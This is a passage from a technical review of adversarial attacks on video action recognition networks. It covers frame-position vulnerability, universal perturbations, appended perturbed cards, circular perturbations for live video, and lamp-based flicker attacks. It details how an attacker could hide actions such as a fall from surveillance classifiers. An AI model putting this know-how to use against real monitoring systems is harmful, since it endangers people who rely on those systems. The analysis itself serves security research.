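The fooling rate for ir-CSN rises somewhat towards both ends of the clip and is highest at the first frame. Hwang and colleagues suggest that zero padding causes this. When a three-frame convolution is centred on the first frame, one of its three inputs is all zeros, so the perturbed frame is one of only two with image content, and the perturbation makes up a larger part of the result.

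The first frame, however, belongs to only two such windows, while a frame in the middle of the clip belongs to three, so perturbing the first frame affects fewer outputs. The conjecture holds only if the stronger effect on each output outweighs the smaller number of outputs. Hwang and colleagues could have checked this by padding with copies of the edge frames instead of zeros, but they do not report doing so.

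Padding might also explain why the last vulnerable frame is the most vulnerable one in the other two networks, I3D and SlowFast. The first layers don't explain this, and in I3D they even give the 31st frame, the last of the eight vulnerable frames, slightly less weight than the seven before it. Later layers also pad the ends of the clip and could favour positions near an edge, but that should favour the first vulnerable frame in the same way.

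### Moving a perturbation to another position

To test whether a perturbation depends on its position, Hwang and colleagues computed one for each of the 32 frames and added it in turn to every frame of the same clip, giving 1,024 pairs of source and target frames for each network. In I3D and SlowFast, perturbations transferred best between vulnerable frames, and they still fooled the networks more often than random noise did. Hwang and colleagues infer that perturbations for vulnerable frames share features.

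Moving a perturbation four frames later also puts it on a different image, because the person or the camera has usually moved. It often still works there, which is an early sign that one pattern might work on more than one image. But this is weaker evidence than a test on unrelated videos, because both frames come from the same video and may look much alike.

Neighbouring frames look even more alike, but transfer between them was relatively high only in I3D and ir-CSN. It was not in SlowFast, where a frame next to a vulnerable one doesn't enter the Slow pathway. The group's two papers agree on SlowFast and ir-CSN but disagree on I3D. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites the earlier results as showing low transfer between nearby frames in I3D. The derivation above also supports low transfer,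 since the neighbours of a vulnerable frame have little weight in the first layer.

The later paper also separates the effect of a perturbation's position in the clip from the effect of the image it is applied to. Hwang and colleagues took 1,900 videos that four networks all classified correctly and perturbed every frame with I-FGSM at ε = 4. The fourth network was X3D, a compact relative of SlowFast's Fast pathway that takes 16 frames. They then built a still clip by repeating one perturbed frame at every position. The perturbation stays on the image it was made for, but it appears at its original position only once. The table shows the share of correct labels.

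| Input | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames perturbed, normal clip | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| One clean frame repeated | 69.1% | 69.4% | 62.3% | 67.4% |
| One perturbed frame repeated | 61.1% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 45.9% |

The second row is the right baseline for the third, because removing all motion already lowers accuracy by 31 to 38 percentage points. In I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, the misplaced perturbations lower it by only another eight to nine points. X3D loses 21.5 points, and Hwang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer well between nearby frames in that network. They also transfer well between nearby frames in ir-CSN, which loses only 9.4 points, so such transfer doesn't guarantee that a perturbation works throughout the clip.

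The researchers also used I-FGSM to attack clean still clips, in which all frames are identical. It produced a clearly different pattern for each frame position. Because the frames are the same, these differences must come from how the network processes each position.

These results are consistent with the high transfer between vulnerable frames. I-FGSM computed the perturbations in the table jointly for the whole clip, so each only had to fool the network in combination with the others, while a one-frame perturbation has to fool it alone. Most of the repeated frames in I3D and SlowFast also came from positions that are not vulnerable.

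A pattern can also work at many positions if the attacker computes it for all of them. When Hwang and colleagues made I-FGSM use the same perturbation in every frame of a moving clip, accuracy fell to 17.9% for I3D, 27.5% for SlowFast, 26.6% for ir-CSN and 8.3% for X3D. This attack is weaker than one that can vary by frame, but much stronger than repeating a frame whose perturbation I-FGSM computed for a single position.

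### Does the architecture cause the pattern?

The derivations for I3D and SlowFast match the observed positions exactly. Hwang and colleagues worked them out after seeing the results, but they had little room to adjust them because the strides, the weights and the choice of frames for the Slow pathway were all fixed before the probe. A pattern with a period of four can start at any of four positions, so a guess would get the starting position right for both networks only one time in 16.

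The first version of Hwang and colleagues' paper concludes that strides and pooling "are related to" the vulnerability, while the published version concludes that structural properties cause it. Between the two versions, they did not run the most direct test, which would be to change a stride or the weights, retrain the network and repeat the probe. They used only already trained models from MMAction2.

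The derivation leads to three predictions for such a test. If I3D's first pooling layer kept all its outputs, the vulnerable frames should appear at every second position from 3 to 31. If training kept the five weights equal, the 31st frame should be no more vulnerable than the 30th. In SlowFast, delaying the Slow pathway's frames by one position should move the vulnerable frames to every fourth position from 2 to 30.

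In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics clips by their importance to six 3D networks. They measured importance in three ways: with gradients in the last convolutional layers, by replacing each frame with zeros, and by replacing it with the average of its two neighbours. The rankings had little in common across networks, as one would expect if a network's design helps determine which frames matter. This evidence is indirect, because a frame's importance is not the same as its vulnerability.

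Their six networks were 50-layer and 101-layer versions of three designs. If strides and frame selection decided the ranking, the two versions of each design should largely agree. Wei, Chen and colleagues describe the correlations between models only as low and do not discuss these pairs separately. If these pairs also agree poorly, then training, depth or clip content must also have a large influence.

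Mu and colleagues searched each video for the best frame to attack and found that this frame varied from video to video in the networks without memory, including I3D. The vulnerable positions could still be fixed, because if about ten of the 40 frames were equally weak, each video's content could determine which of the ten was best. They don't report whether the chosen frames were regularly spaced, and their I3D model differs from the one that Hwang and colleagues probed.

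All the networks in these position tests are convolutional, except CNN+LSTM, which is partly convolutional, so the derived positions may not apply to video transformers.

Even for convolutional networks, strides explain which frames are most vulnerable to a one-frame attack better than they explain why the attack works at all. Hwang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to efforts to process time efficiently. Yet ir-CSN, which skips no frames in its first layers, is vulnerable at all 32 frame positions when ε is 16. Removing the early strides from I3D might therefore make more frames vulnerable instead of fixing the problem.

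## Universal perturbations confined to one or a few frames

In I3D and SlowFast, a perturbation computed for one vulnerable frame often still fools the model when applied to another vulnerable frame of the same clip, where the image has changed only a little. But a universal perturbation has to work on frames from unrelated videos.

### Building one pattern from many videos

Hwang and colleagues start with K labelled videos and a pattern P that is zero at every pixel. At each step, they add the current pattern to the chosen frame of every video and compute the gradient of each clip's loss with respect to that frame. They sum the gradients over all videos, keep only the sign of the sum at each pixel, and move the pattern by ε/N in that direction:

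$$P_{n+1} = P_n + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\left(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K\right)$$

Pₙ is the pattern after n steps, and gₖ is the gradient of the loss J for the k-th clip with Pₙ added. In the basic version, the pattern is added only to the most vulnerable frame. If it is added to several frames, gₖ is the sum of their gradients. With N = 100 and ε = 32, each step changes a value by 0.32, so the pattern cannot exceed 32. Clipping keeps the perturbed frame's pixel values between 0 and 255.

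The first version of the paper uses the plain sum. In the published version, Hwang and colleagues divide the sum by K to get an average. The pattern is the same either way, because the update uses only the sign, which doesn't change when dividing by a positive number.

Suppose three videos have gradients of +0.9, −0.2 and −0.3 at one pixel. The sum is +0.4 and the average is +0.13. Both are positive, so the pattern's value at this pixel rises by 0.32 either way. For a small step, each video's loss changes by roughly its gradient times the step.

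| Video | Gradient | Change in loss with the shared step | Change in loss with the best step for this video alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | +0.288 | +0.288 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.064 | +0.064 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.096 | +0.096 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.128 | +0.448 |

The shared step makes two of the three videos slightly easier to recognise, because they need a lower value at this pixel. The total loss still rises because A's gradient is larger than the other two combined. A separate step for each video would raise the total loss 3.5 times as much.

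Videos with large gradients therefore influence the pattern most. If J is the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers, the gradient is close to zero for a video that the network labels correctly with near certainty and tends to be much larger for one it mislabels. Videos that the pattern already fools could then dominate the sum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm for still images avoids this by skipping images whose label has already changed. Hwang and colleagues don't name their loss function, so it is unclear whether this affects their patterns.

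With 1,500 videos and 100 steps, the attacker needs 150,000 gradient computations, as many as for attacking 5,000 clips individually at 30 steps each. After that, the attacker only has to add the perturbation to each new clip.

### Tests on 1,000 new videos

Hwang and colleagues built patterns from 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 videos and tested them on 1,000 other Kinetics-400 videos. Building a pattern from more videos usually raised the fooling rate. They also built patterns from all eight vulnerable frames of I3D and SlowFast instead of only the most vulnerable one.

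| Frames used to build the pattern | Videos used | ε | Models | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most vulnerable frame | 1,500 | 32 | I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN | above 80% |
| All vulnerable frames | 500 or 1,000 | 32, 48 or 64 | I3D, SlowFast | above 90% |
| All vulnerable frames | 200 | 48 or 64 | I3D, SlowFast | above 90% |

Taking eight frames from each of 200 videos gives 1,600 frames, slightly more than the 1,500 from taking one frame from each of 1,500 videos. Frames from the same video look alike, but they come from different positions in the clip, so the sum favours features that work at all eight positions. The extra frames also add little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every frame in a clip.

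It is not entirely clear whether the results above 90% come from perturbing a single frame. Hwang and colleagues add the pattern to all eight frames at once while constructing it, but write that for the test they injected it into "the most vulnerable frames". Elsewhere in the paper, this plural means one frame per model, and it probably means the same here. If all eight frames were perturbed in the test clips, only the results above 80% would show the effect of perturbing a single frame.

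The pattern's size alone cannot explain these rates. Random noise that changed values in one frame by up to 64 grey levels, and by 32 on average, fooled the same three networks on at most 12% of clips. A universal pattern with ε = 32 changes no value by more than 32 grey levels, yet it fooled them on over 80%.

The patterns also work on actions absent from the videos used to construct them. Kinetics-400 has 400 classes, so 200 construction videos leave at least 200 classes unrepresented. If the test videos are spread evenly over the classes, at least half of them show an unrepresented action. With a fooling rate above 90%, the pattern failed on fewer than 10% of the test clips, so even if every failure involved an unrepresented action, it still fooled the network on more than 80% of the clips showing such actions.

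Each Kinetics video also comes from a different YouTube source, so the test videos are unlikely to include near-copies of the videos used to construct the pattern. The test is therefore good evidence that the pattern exploits something the network does with most Kinetics videos, whatever they show.

Hwang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about other kinds of footage. The videos used to construct and test the patterns come from one dataset, with the same labels and the same methods of selection and trimming. A fixed surveillance camera produces darker, more static pictures from unusual angles, and they did not test the patterns on anything similar. They also tested each pattern on the network that had supplied its gradients and placed it exactly at a vulnerable position, which requires knowing where the clip begins.

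The rates may also include errors that the networks make without an attack, because Hwang and colleagues don't mention removing misclassified videos from the 1,000. If SlowFast misclassified its usual 23% of clips and these all counted as successful attacks, a reported rate of 80% would mean the pattern fooled the network on 74% of the clips it had labelled correctly, and a reported rate of 90% would mean 87%.

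In a further test, the patterns built from the single most vulnerable frame of 1,500 videos, with ε = 48, were added at every position in turn. Fooling rates were also high at the other vulnerable positions. An attacker who places the pattern four frames too early or too late would therefore still often succeed against I3D or SlowFast.

### Why one pattern needs a larger amplitude

The video-specific one-frame attack used ε from 2 to 16, while the universal patterns used 32 to 64. To fool 80% of clips, the video-specific attack needed an ε of about 2 for I3D, between 2 and 4 for SlowFast, and slightly more than 4 for ir-CSN. The universal pattern fooled more than 80% of clips on all three models at ε = 32, roughly 8 to 16 times as large. The real ratio could be smaller, because Hwang and colleagues report no universal results below ε = 32, but they do say that universal perturbations require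 larger ε and more steps.

A video-specific attack can change every pixel in the best direction for its clip. A universal pattern changes some of a clip's pixels in the wrong direction, which undoes part of the damage, as in the example with three videos. Suppose all pixels matter equally and the loss changes in proportion to the step. If the pattern has the right direction at 55% of the pixels and the wrong one at 45%, its net effect is 10% of that of a video-specific perturbation with the same ε, so it needs ten times the amplitude to have the same effect. Similarly, a ratio of 8 to 16 corresponds to the right direction at 53% to 56% of the pixels. Real networks don't respond so proportionally to changes of this size, but the calculation shows that a pattern can work on many videos even if it has the right direction at only slightly more than half of each video's pixels.

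A universal pattern probably needs a larger amplitude when it is confined to one frame. The universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed only 10 grey levels on still images, but they covered the network's whole input, whereas a one-frame pattern covers only 1/32 of a 32-frame clip.

An ε of 32 is about an eighth of the range from black to white, and 64 is a quarter. The largest ε that Hwang and colleagues showed to viewers was 16, so their viewer test doesn't show that the universal patterns are invisible. A fooling rate for a universal pattern at ε = 16 would have allowed a comparison with the viewer test.

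### Perturbing more frames

Wei and colleagues had already computed universal perturbations for networks with memory, using all training videos of UCF101. The result fooled the network on 100% of the training videos and 95.2% of the test videos, a drop of 4.8 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues give no fooling rates for the videos they used to construct their patterns, so the same drop cannot be calculated.

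The 95.2% result comes from a perturbation that alters at least half the frames, and possibly all of them. Wei and colleagues state a default of altering the first 20 of 40 frames for this group of experiments, but they also refer readers to pictures of a universal perturbation that fades over time and was computed for the whole clip. They describe the pictured videos as imperceptibly changed, but don't report the perturbation's size in the cross-video test. They also don't specify whether their UCF101 test set excludes recordings that appear in the training set.

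Another way to limit a universal perturbation is to restrict how many pixels it changes. In *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, Li and Wang changed 1% of the pixels in a video and reduced the accuracy of a 3D network to 5% or less on UCF101 and HMDB51. In a 32-frame clip, 1% of the pixels would fill only about a third of one frame, but Li and Wang describe sparse attacks as making larger, perceptible changes to the selected pixels. They also propose a variant that places a patch in only some of the frames.

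Several recent universal attacks add the pattern to every frame. *FeatureFool* (2025) takes its pattern from a single frame but adds it to every frame because video models select different frames. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) averages the loss gradient over all frames of a video, and *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) adds one pattern to every frame to disrupt software that outlines an object. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) uses universal perturbations to stop people from customising video generators with someone's footage. Repeating a one-frame pattern in every frame gave too little protection, so the method uses a sequence of different patterns. Its target is a network that compresses video over time, so this result is weak evidence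 of how well perturbing one frame works against an action recognizer.

### Perturbing a "thanks for watching" card

The attacks above all alter frames of the original video. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, add new frames instead, typically a black card with the words "thanks for watching", and perturb only those. In their basic setting, the recognizer receives 28 frames, two of which are perturbed cards. To compute a universal perturbation E for the cards, they minimise

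$$\lambda \lVert E \rVert_\infty - \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n\, J(\hat{X}_n, y_n)$$

‖E‖∞ is the largest change to any value, X̂ₙ is the n-th video with the perturbed cards added, and αₙ sets how much that video contributes. The method resembles that of Wei and colleagues, except that the perturbation is always added to the same picture.

The table compares universal perturbations on the cards with those on the videos' own frames. The two I3D versions come from different image networks. ResNet3D is another 3D network, and P3D replaces each 3D convolution with one over space and one over time.

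| Model | UCF101, own frames | UCF101, cards | HMDB51, own frames | HMDB51, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-ResNet | 95.4% | 98.1% | 93.0% | 97.8% |
| I3D-Inception | 2.6% | 69.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| CNN+LSTM | 18.1% | 47.1% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| C3D | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| ResNet3D | 45.2% | 96.6% | 58.6% | 94.1% |
| P3D | 20.7% | 98.4% | 46.9% | 97.4% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the cards' advantage to the directions of the gradients. When the perturbation is added to the videos' own frames, the gradients from different videos point in different directions, so the steps partly cancel. The card is the same for every video, so the steps agree more often and add up. In the example with three videos, this would mean all three gradients had the same sign.

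The perturbation sizes fit this explanation. On the videos' own frames, the universal perturbation for P3D was about half the size of the video-specific one, as expected if the steps cancelled. On the cards, the universal perturbations were usually larger than those on the videos' own frames, which makes the fooling rates harder to compare. The comparison is fairer for P3D on HMDB51, where the two universal perturbations were almost equal in size (0.15 on the cards and 0.16 on the videos' own frames) and the cards still doubled the fooling rate.

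Chen and colleagues fooled I3D-Inception on 100% of HMDB51 videos with perturbations computed for each video, but on only 2.3% with a universal perturbation. Evidently, one perturbation may not work for many videos even when they share the same card.

Universal perturbations also need to be larger here. On UCF101, those on the cards were on average roughly 8 to 16 times as large as the video-specific ones, although their fooling rates were often lower. The largest average on UCF101 was 1.25, but Chen and colleagues don't state the unit. If it is in grey levels, the noise on the card is very faint. If it is on the networks' input scale of 0 to 1, it amounts to about 100 grey levels per colour channel, which would cover the card in obvious noise.

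Compared with the other universal results, these rates are also weaker evidence of how the attack would perform on new videos. Chen and colleagues describe no separate set of videos for constructing the universal perturbation, and they set the maximum number of steps at ten times "the number of testing videos". This suggests that they computed the perturbation from the same videos they tested it on. If so, their rates should be compared with the 100% that Wei and colleagues reached on training videos, and the rates on unseen videos could be lower.

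### Visible but perhaps not suspicious

Viewers can easily see an added card, but Chen and colleagues expect people to take it for an ordinary ending. In the version published in 2021, they assume that people perceive a video with a few such frames as close to the original, even though its pixel values are very different. They did not test this assumption on viewers.

In other experiments, all with video-specific perturbations, Chen and colleagues tested how freely an attacker could vary the card. Fooling rates stayed above 95% with a white background or a different font. When they confined the perturbation to the letters, which cover 11% to 16% of the card, it still fooled I3D-ResNet, CNN+LSTM and P3D on 75% to 91% of videos, but the other three models on less than 30%. They also inserted the cards at six positions from the start of the clip to the end, and the fooling rate was at least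 94% at every position. However, a closing card would look strange in the middle of a video, so the disguise works best at the end.

The cards' short duration makes the disguise less convincing. UCF101 videos run at 25 frames per second, so two cards last 80 milliseconds, while a real closing card stays up long enough to read. Viewers would see a flash of text, which could look like an editing error. If the attacker kept the card on screen for several seconds, a clip taken from the end of the video could consist entirely of cards.

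The recognizers in these experiments also process only the first 28 frames of each video, just over a second. The average UCF101 video lasts about seven seconds, so they would never process a card at its end. To fool them, the attacker would have to cut the video to about one second or show "thanks for watching" while the action was still going on.

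## Universal perturbations for continuous video with unknown timing

Chen and colleagues' recognizers always took the first 28 frames of a video, so the attacker knew where every clip began. With a live camera, however, the recognizer's sliding window can start at any frame, and the attacker can't determine which one from the network's weights.

An attacker who knew where the first window starts could still be misaligned with later ones. Suppose the windows are 16 frames long and a 16-frame perturbation repeats from the start of the first window. If the window moves eight frames at a time, the second window receives frames 9 to 16 of one copy followed by frames 1 to 8 of the next.

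An earlier attack on Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service avoided the problem of unknown timing by assuming that the attacker knew which frame the service started from. Li, Neupane and colleagues write in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* that the service based its decisions on the first frame of every second, so such an attacker needed to alter only one frame per second.

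Replacing the live feed with old footage would also make the timing irrelevant, but Li and colleagues think people would notice. An attacker who wants to hide a fall in a care home doesn't know when or where it will happen, so the old footage would have to run on every camera for long periods and show the right people, weather and surroundings.

### The boundary effect

A perturbation loses strength when it is out of step with a clip, which Li and colleagues call the boundary effect. To measure this, they attacked C3D with I-FGSM, computed a separate perturbation for each of the 16 possible alignments of a clip, and compared the patterns added to the same frame. When a frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in the other, the two patterns had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Position may not be the only cause, because some of the frame's neighbours also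 differ between the two clips. But Hwang and colleagues also found different patterns at different positions in still clips, where all frames are identical.

The fooling rate fell as the offset grew, then recovered as the offset approached 15 frames. This is expected with a repeating 16-frame pattern, because being 15 frames late is the same as being one frame early.

Computing the perturbation from clips with many different starting points does not remove the effect. Li and colleagues did this for their ordinary universal perturbations too. Varying the starting points makes a perturbation work on any stretch of video, but the recognizer still receives the end of one copy joined to the beginning of the next, a combination that never occurred in training.

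### Training on shifted copies

Hwang and colleagues build a universal pattern by summing gradients, while Li and colleagues train a second network, a generator, to produce one. The generator turns a list of 100 random numbers into a 16-frame perturbation with every value between −10 and +10 grey levels. Li and colleagues add the perturbation to training clips, run C3D on the result and adjust the generator's weights, keeping C3D's weights fixed.

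The perturbation has to run all the time, because the attacker can't predict when the action to be hidden will occur. It should therefore leave every other action alone. Li and colleagues write both aims into one loss, which the generator's training minimises:

$$\lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\big[1 - Q_{c(x)}(x+p)\big] \; + \; \sum_{x \in S} -\log Q_{c(x)}(x+p)$$

T is the set of clips that show the target action, S is the set of all other clips, p is the perturbation, and Q with the subscript c(x) is the probability that C3D gives to the correct label of clip x. A target clip adds 2.3 to the first sum if its correct label keeps a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if that probability falls to 0.1. The second sum reverses this for the other clips, so the loss is low when C3D fails on the target action and succeeds on everything else. The constant λ sets the weight of the first sum. Half of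 each training batch came from the target class, so λ = 1 gave hiding one action about as much weight as keeping all the others correctly classified.

A perturbation trained this way is dual-purpose but still depends on timing. To remove this dependence, Li and colleagues cyclically shift the perturbation before adding it to the clip. A shift by one turns the frames p₁, p₂, … p₁₆ into p₁₆, p₁, … p₁₅. They then sum the loss over all the shifts. In the conference slides for *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), they describe drawing a random shift during training, which approximates that sum without running C3D 16 times per clip.

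A circular dual-purpose universal perturbation (C-DUP) repeats a 16-frame pattern throughout the video. Any 16 consecutive frames form one of the pattern's 16 cyclic shifts, so training on those shifts covers every starting point and every step size of the window. This works only if the pattern repeats at exactly the clip length and the clip skips no frames. For a recognizer that takes every second frame, the attacker could show each frame of the pattern twice in a row, and the clip would again contain one complete cycle.

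### Hiding one action and sparing the rest

Li and colleagues tested the perturbations on UCF101 and on Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures recorded by crowd workers. Many UCF101 actions are recognisable from a single frame, but recognising whether a hand in Jester is sliding left or right requires seeing it move.

With known timing, a universal perturbation that was not designed to spare other actions made C3D mislabel 84.0% of the "apply lipstick" clips in UCF101, but C3D then labelled only 45.2% of the other clips correctly. With the dual-purpose version, which was designed to spare them, C3D mislabelled 84.5% of the "apply lipstick" clips and labelled 88.0% of the others correctly, so sparing the other actions did not make the attack less effective on this target.

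The next table covers unknown timing. The dual-purpose and circular rates are averages over all offsets. In the last row for each action, Li and colleagues add the same pattern to every frame.

| Target action | Perturbation | Target clips mislabelled | Other clips labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF101) | None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| | Dual-purpose | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| | Circular | 84.0% | 87.5% |
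| | One pattern | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| | Dual-purpose | 52.4% | 82.4% |
| | Circular | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| | One pattern | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| Shaking hands (Jester) | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| | Dual-purpose | 57.8% | not stated |
| | Circular | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| | One pattern | 70.9% | 54.8% |

Two entries are uncertain. For "lipstick", Li and colleagues swap the circular perturbation's two rates in a later passage. Both rates are above 80% either way, but small differences between rows are meaningless. For "shaking hands", 57.78% appears both as the dual-purpose rate on target clips and as the circular rate on other clips. One of them may be a copying error, though the circular rate fits well with the 54.8% in the row below.

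Training on shifted copies raised the target rate by about 16 percentage points for lipstick, 33 for the sliding hand and 21 for shaking hands. In one lipstick clip, the ordinary dual-purpose perturbation worked only at offsets 0, 1, 2 and 15, while the circular one worked at all 16 offsets.

The UCF101 rates are imprecise because the test set has only about 37 videos per class (3,783 videos in 101 classes). A rate of 84% on 37 videos has a standard error of six points. The Jester test set has about 550 videos per gesture, so its rates are more precise.

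The "shaking hands" result weakens the claim that the attack is selective. C3D mislabels about one in ten clips of other gestures without an attack and more than four in ten with the circular perturbation. Li and colleagues still consider the attack reasonably stealthy, but an operator would probably notice that many errors.

They attribute the difficulty to Jester having no other gesture that moves like shaking hands. A sliding hand, by contrast, can be misclassified as "sliding two fingers right", which has almost the same motion, and lipstick clips can be misclassified as "apply eye makeup". The explanation is plausible but rests on one gesture with a close match and one without. If it holds, the attack hides an action mainly by making the classifier mistake it for a similar one, which would still keep an alarm from going off if it responds only to the exact label.

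### One pattern on every frame

Li and colleagues found that the 16 frames of the circular perturbation for UCF101 were nearly alike. They therefore trained a generator to produce a single perturbation frame, which they copied to every position. All cyclic shifts of the resulting sequence are identical, so neither timing nor clip length matters.

A constant perturbation does about as well as 16 separate frames on lipstick and the sliding hand. It does worse on shaking hands, where the circular perturbation changes more over time. These results are consistent with the idea that C3D recognises most UCF101 actions by appearance, which a constant pattern can disturb.

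A constant pattern would also be easier to apply. Li and colleagues suggest that a transparent film on the camera lens could carry it, but all their results come from adding pixel values to digital video. They describe the effect on the picture as quasi-imperceptible and print sample frames, but they did not test this with viewers.

### Changing the colour of whole frames

Pony, Naeh and Mannor, in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2021), instead change every pixel of a frame by the same red, green and blue amounts, and vary these three amounts from frame to frame. Their I3D model takes 90 frames, so the perturbation consists of 270 numbers. A 16-frame perturbation for C3D that sets each pixel separately has 602,112.

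They optimised these numbers by gradient, penalising colour shifts that were large or changed abruptly. They optimised the universal version on about 20,000 Kinetics-400 videos and tested it on 5,000 others, after removing videos that the network already mislabelled. With known timing, the pattern fooled I3D on 93.0% of the test videos.

The time-invariant version uses the same idea as Li and colleagues' circular perturbation. At each training step, every video receives the pattern with a random cyclic shift, and testing also uses random shifts. The fooling rate was 83.1%, ten percentage points lower than without time invariance. The perturbation was also larger, with the average colour shift rising from 15.5% to 18.0% of the pixel range, or from about 40 to 46 grey levels.

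It is unclear how much of this comes from training on shifts, because Pony and colleagues' results table does not include the synchronised pattern at a random offset. Li and colleagues make that comparison for the dual-purpose perturbation.

Their control with random flicker is more informative. They compared the optimised pattern, with known timing, to flicker that jumps at random between that pattern's lowest and highest values. They limited the largest colour shift to between 5% and 20% of the pixel range.

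| Largest shift, share of pixel range | In grey levels | Optimised flicker, I3D | Random flicker, I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 26 | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 15% | 38 | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 51 | 93.0% | 48.0% |

Strong flicker changes the label of 48.0% of the videos without any optimisation. This is the right baseline for the optimised perturbation's 93.0%, so optimisation adds 45 points. The order of the optimised values in time also matters. When Pony and colleagues shuffled them across frames and colours, the rate fell to 42.0%.

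Random flicker needs no synchronisation, so the same baseline applies to the time-invariant pattern. If random flicker and the time-invariant pattern are about equally strong, as their average shifts suggest, optimisation contributes about 35 points of the pattern's 83.1% fooling rate. The baseline is higher for R3D, one of three other 3D networks in the study, where shuffled flicker reached 57.6% and the optimised pattern 90.3%. The time-invariant rate is for I3D only.

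The attack also weakens quickly as the colour shifts get smaller, as the table shows. At 13 grey levels, close to the limit of 10 in Li and colleagues' experiments, the universal flicker fails on about three videos in four. A small universal perturbation apparently needs spatial detail, at least if it must work on every action.

### The lamp demonstration

A colour shift across the whole picture resembles a change of lighting, so a lamp can produce it without access to the video. Pony and colleagues showed this by filming people performing actions in a room where a computer-controlled coloured bulb produced the pattern of colour shifts.

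In one of the two versions shown, the pattern was computed from an earlier recording of the same kind of scene. In the example, I3D classified the video as "ironing" until the lamp began to play the pattern, then switched to "drawing". The label changed after a delay because the 90-frame clip first had to fill with altered frames, and the correct label returned just as gradually after the pattern stopped.

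The other version used a universal, time-invariant pattern and required no knowledge of the scene. Pony and colleagues state that in this version "the pattern is visible to the human observer", because a pattern that must work on any action at any offset has to be strong. The evidence for both versions consists of video examples rather than a fooling rate over many trials, so it shows that the attack can work through a camera but not how often it does.

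Pony and colleagues' best case for an unnoticeable attack rests on patterns computed for single videos, which fooled I3D every time with an average shift of 1.0% of the pixel range, or under three grey levels. The universal pattern's average shift is more than 15 times as large. They suggest using the visible patterns against systems that nobody watches, or where an observer would take the flicker for a fault. In both cases the attack is no longer invisible, and the attacker can only hope to avoid suspicion.

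### Four frames in every 32

Hwang and colleagues' approach needs no training on shifts. I3D and SlowFast are vulnerable at every fourth position, so a perturbed frame lands on a vulnerable position for one starting point in four. Perturbing four frames whose positions have different remainders when divided by 4 covers all the starting points.

The paper's example perturbs frames 1, 10, 19 and 24, which leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 0 when divided by 4. The pattern repeats every 32 frames, so the next perturbed frame is 33. I3D's vulnerable positions (3, 7, … 31) all have remainder 3, and SlowFast's (1, 5, … 29) all have remainder 1. The table shows where the perturbed frames fall as the clip's start moves.

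| Clip starts at frame | Perturbed positions in the clip | Vulnerable in I3D | Vulnerable in SlowFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 10, 19, 24 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 9, 18, 23, 32 | 23 | 9 |
| 3 | 8, 17, 22, 31 | 31 | 17 |
| 4 | 7, 16, 21, 30 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 6, 15, 20, 29 | 15 | 29 |

Wherever a clip starts, exactly one perturbed frame falls at a vulnerable position. Because this position changes, Hwang and colleagues use a pattern computed from all the vulnerable frames rather than one tailored to the most vulnerable frame. The simplest version of the scheme perturbs the first four frames in every 32.

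With unknown timing, patterns built from 1,000 videos had a fooling rate above 70% on both networks, whereas patterns of the same kind exceeded 90% when the timing was known. One likely reason for the drop is that the perturbed frame no longer always falls where the network is most vulnerable. For I3D, that position is the 31st frame, and the perturbed frame lands there for only four of the 32 possible starting points.

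This attack changes an eighth of all frames rather than a single one, or nearly four per second at 30 frames per second, for as long as it runs. The perturbations presumably have the same amplitude as Hwang and colleagues' other universal patterns, 32 to 64 grey levels. Their viewer test covered neither amplitudes in that range nor clips with more than one perturbed frame.

Skipped frames create a further difficulty, which Hwang and colleagues do not discuss. MMAction2's I3D takes every second frame of the video. If an attacker spaced the perturbations by counting every video frame, a clip starting at frame 1 would contain perturbed frames only at positions 1, 10, 17 and 26, and I3D is not vulnerable at any of these. The attacker would have to count only the frames the network receives. Without knowing whether these are the odd or the even ones, the attacker would also have to perturb two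 neighbouring frames each time. This would perturb eight frames in every 64, so the share would stay at an eighth, but each flash would last twice as long.

Hwang and colleagues say their scheme is more efficient because the other two methods must consider every offset during construction. The gain may be small, since those methods can draw one random shift per training step instead of trying every shift. Their scheme also depends on vulnerable frames being regularly spaced, and they report no time-invariant result for ir-CSN, which lacks this spacing.

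### Why the rates don't form a ranking

| Attack | Frames changed | Size of change, in grey levels | Models | Fooling rate with unknown timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, circular | All | At most 10 | C3D | 79% to 85% of target clips |
| Li and colleagues, one pattern | All | At most 10 | C3D | 71% to 88% of target clips |
| Pony and colleagues | All | About 46 on average | I3D with 90 frames | 83.1% |
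| Hwang and colleagues | 4 in 32 | Limit of 32 to 64 | I3D with 32 frames, SlowFast | Above 70% |

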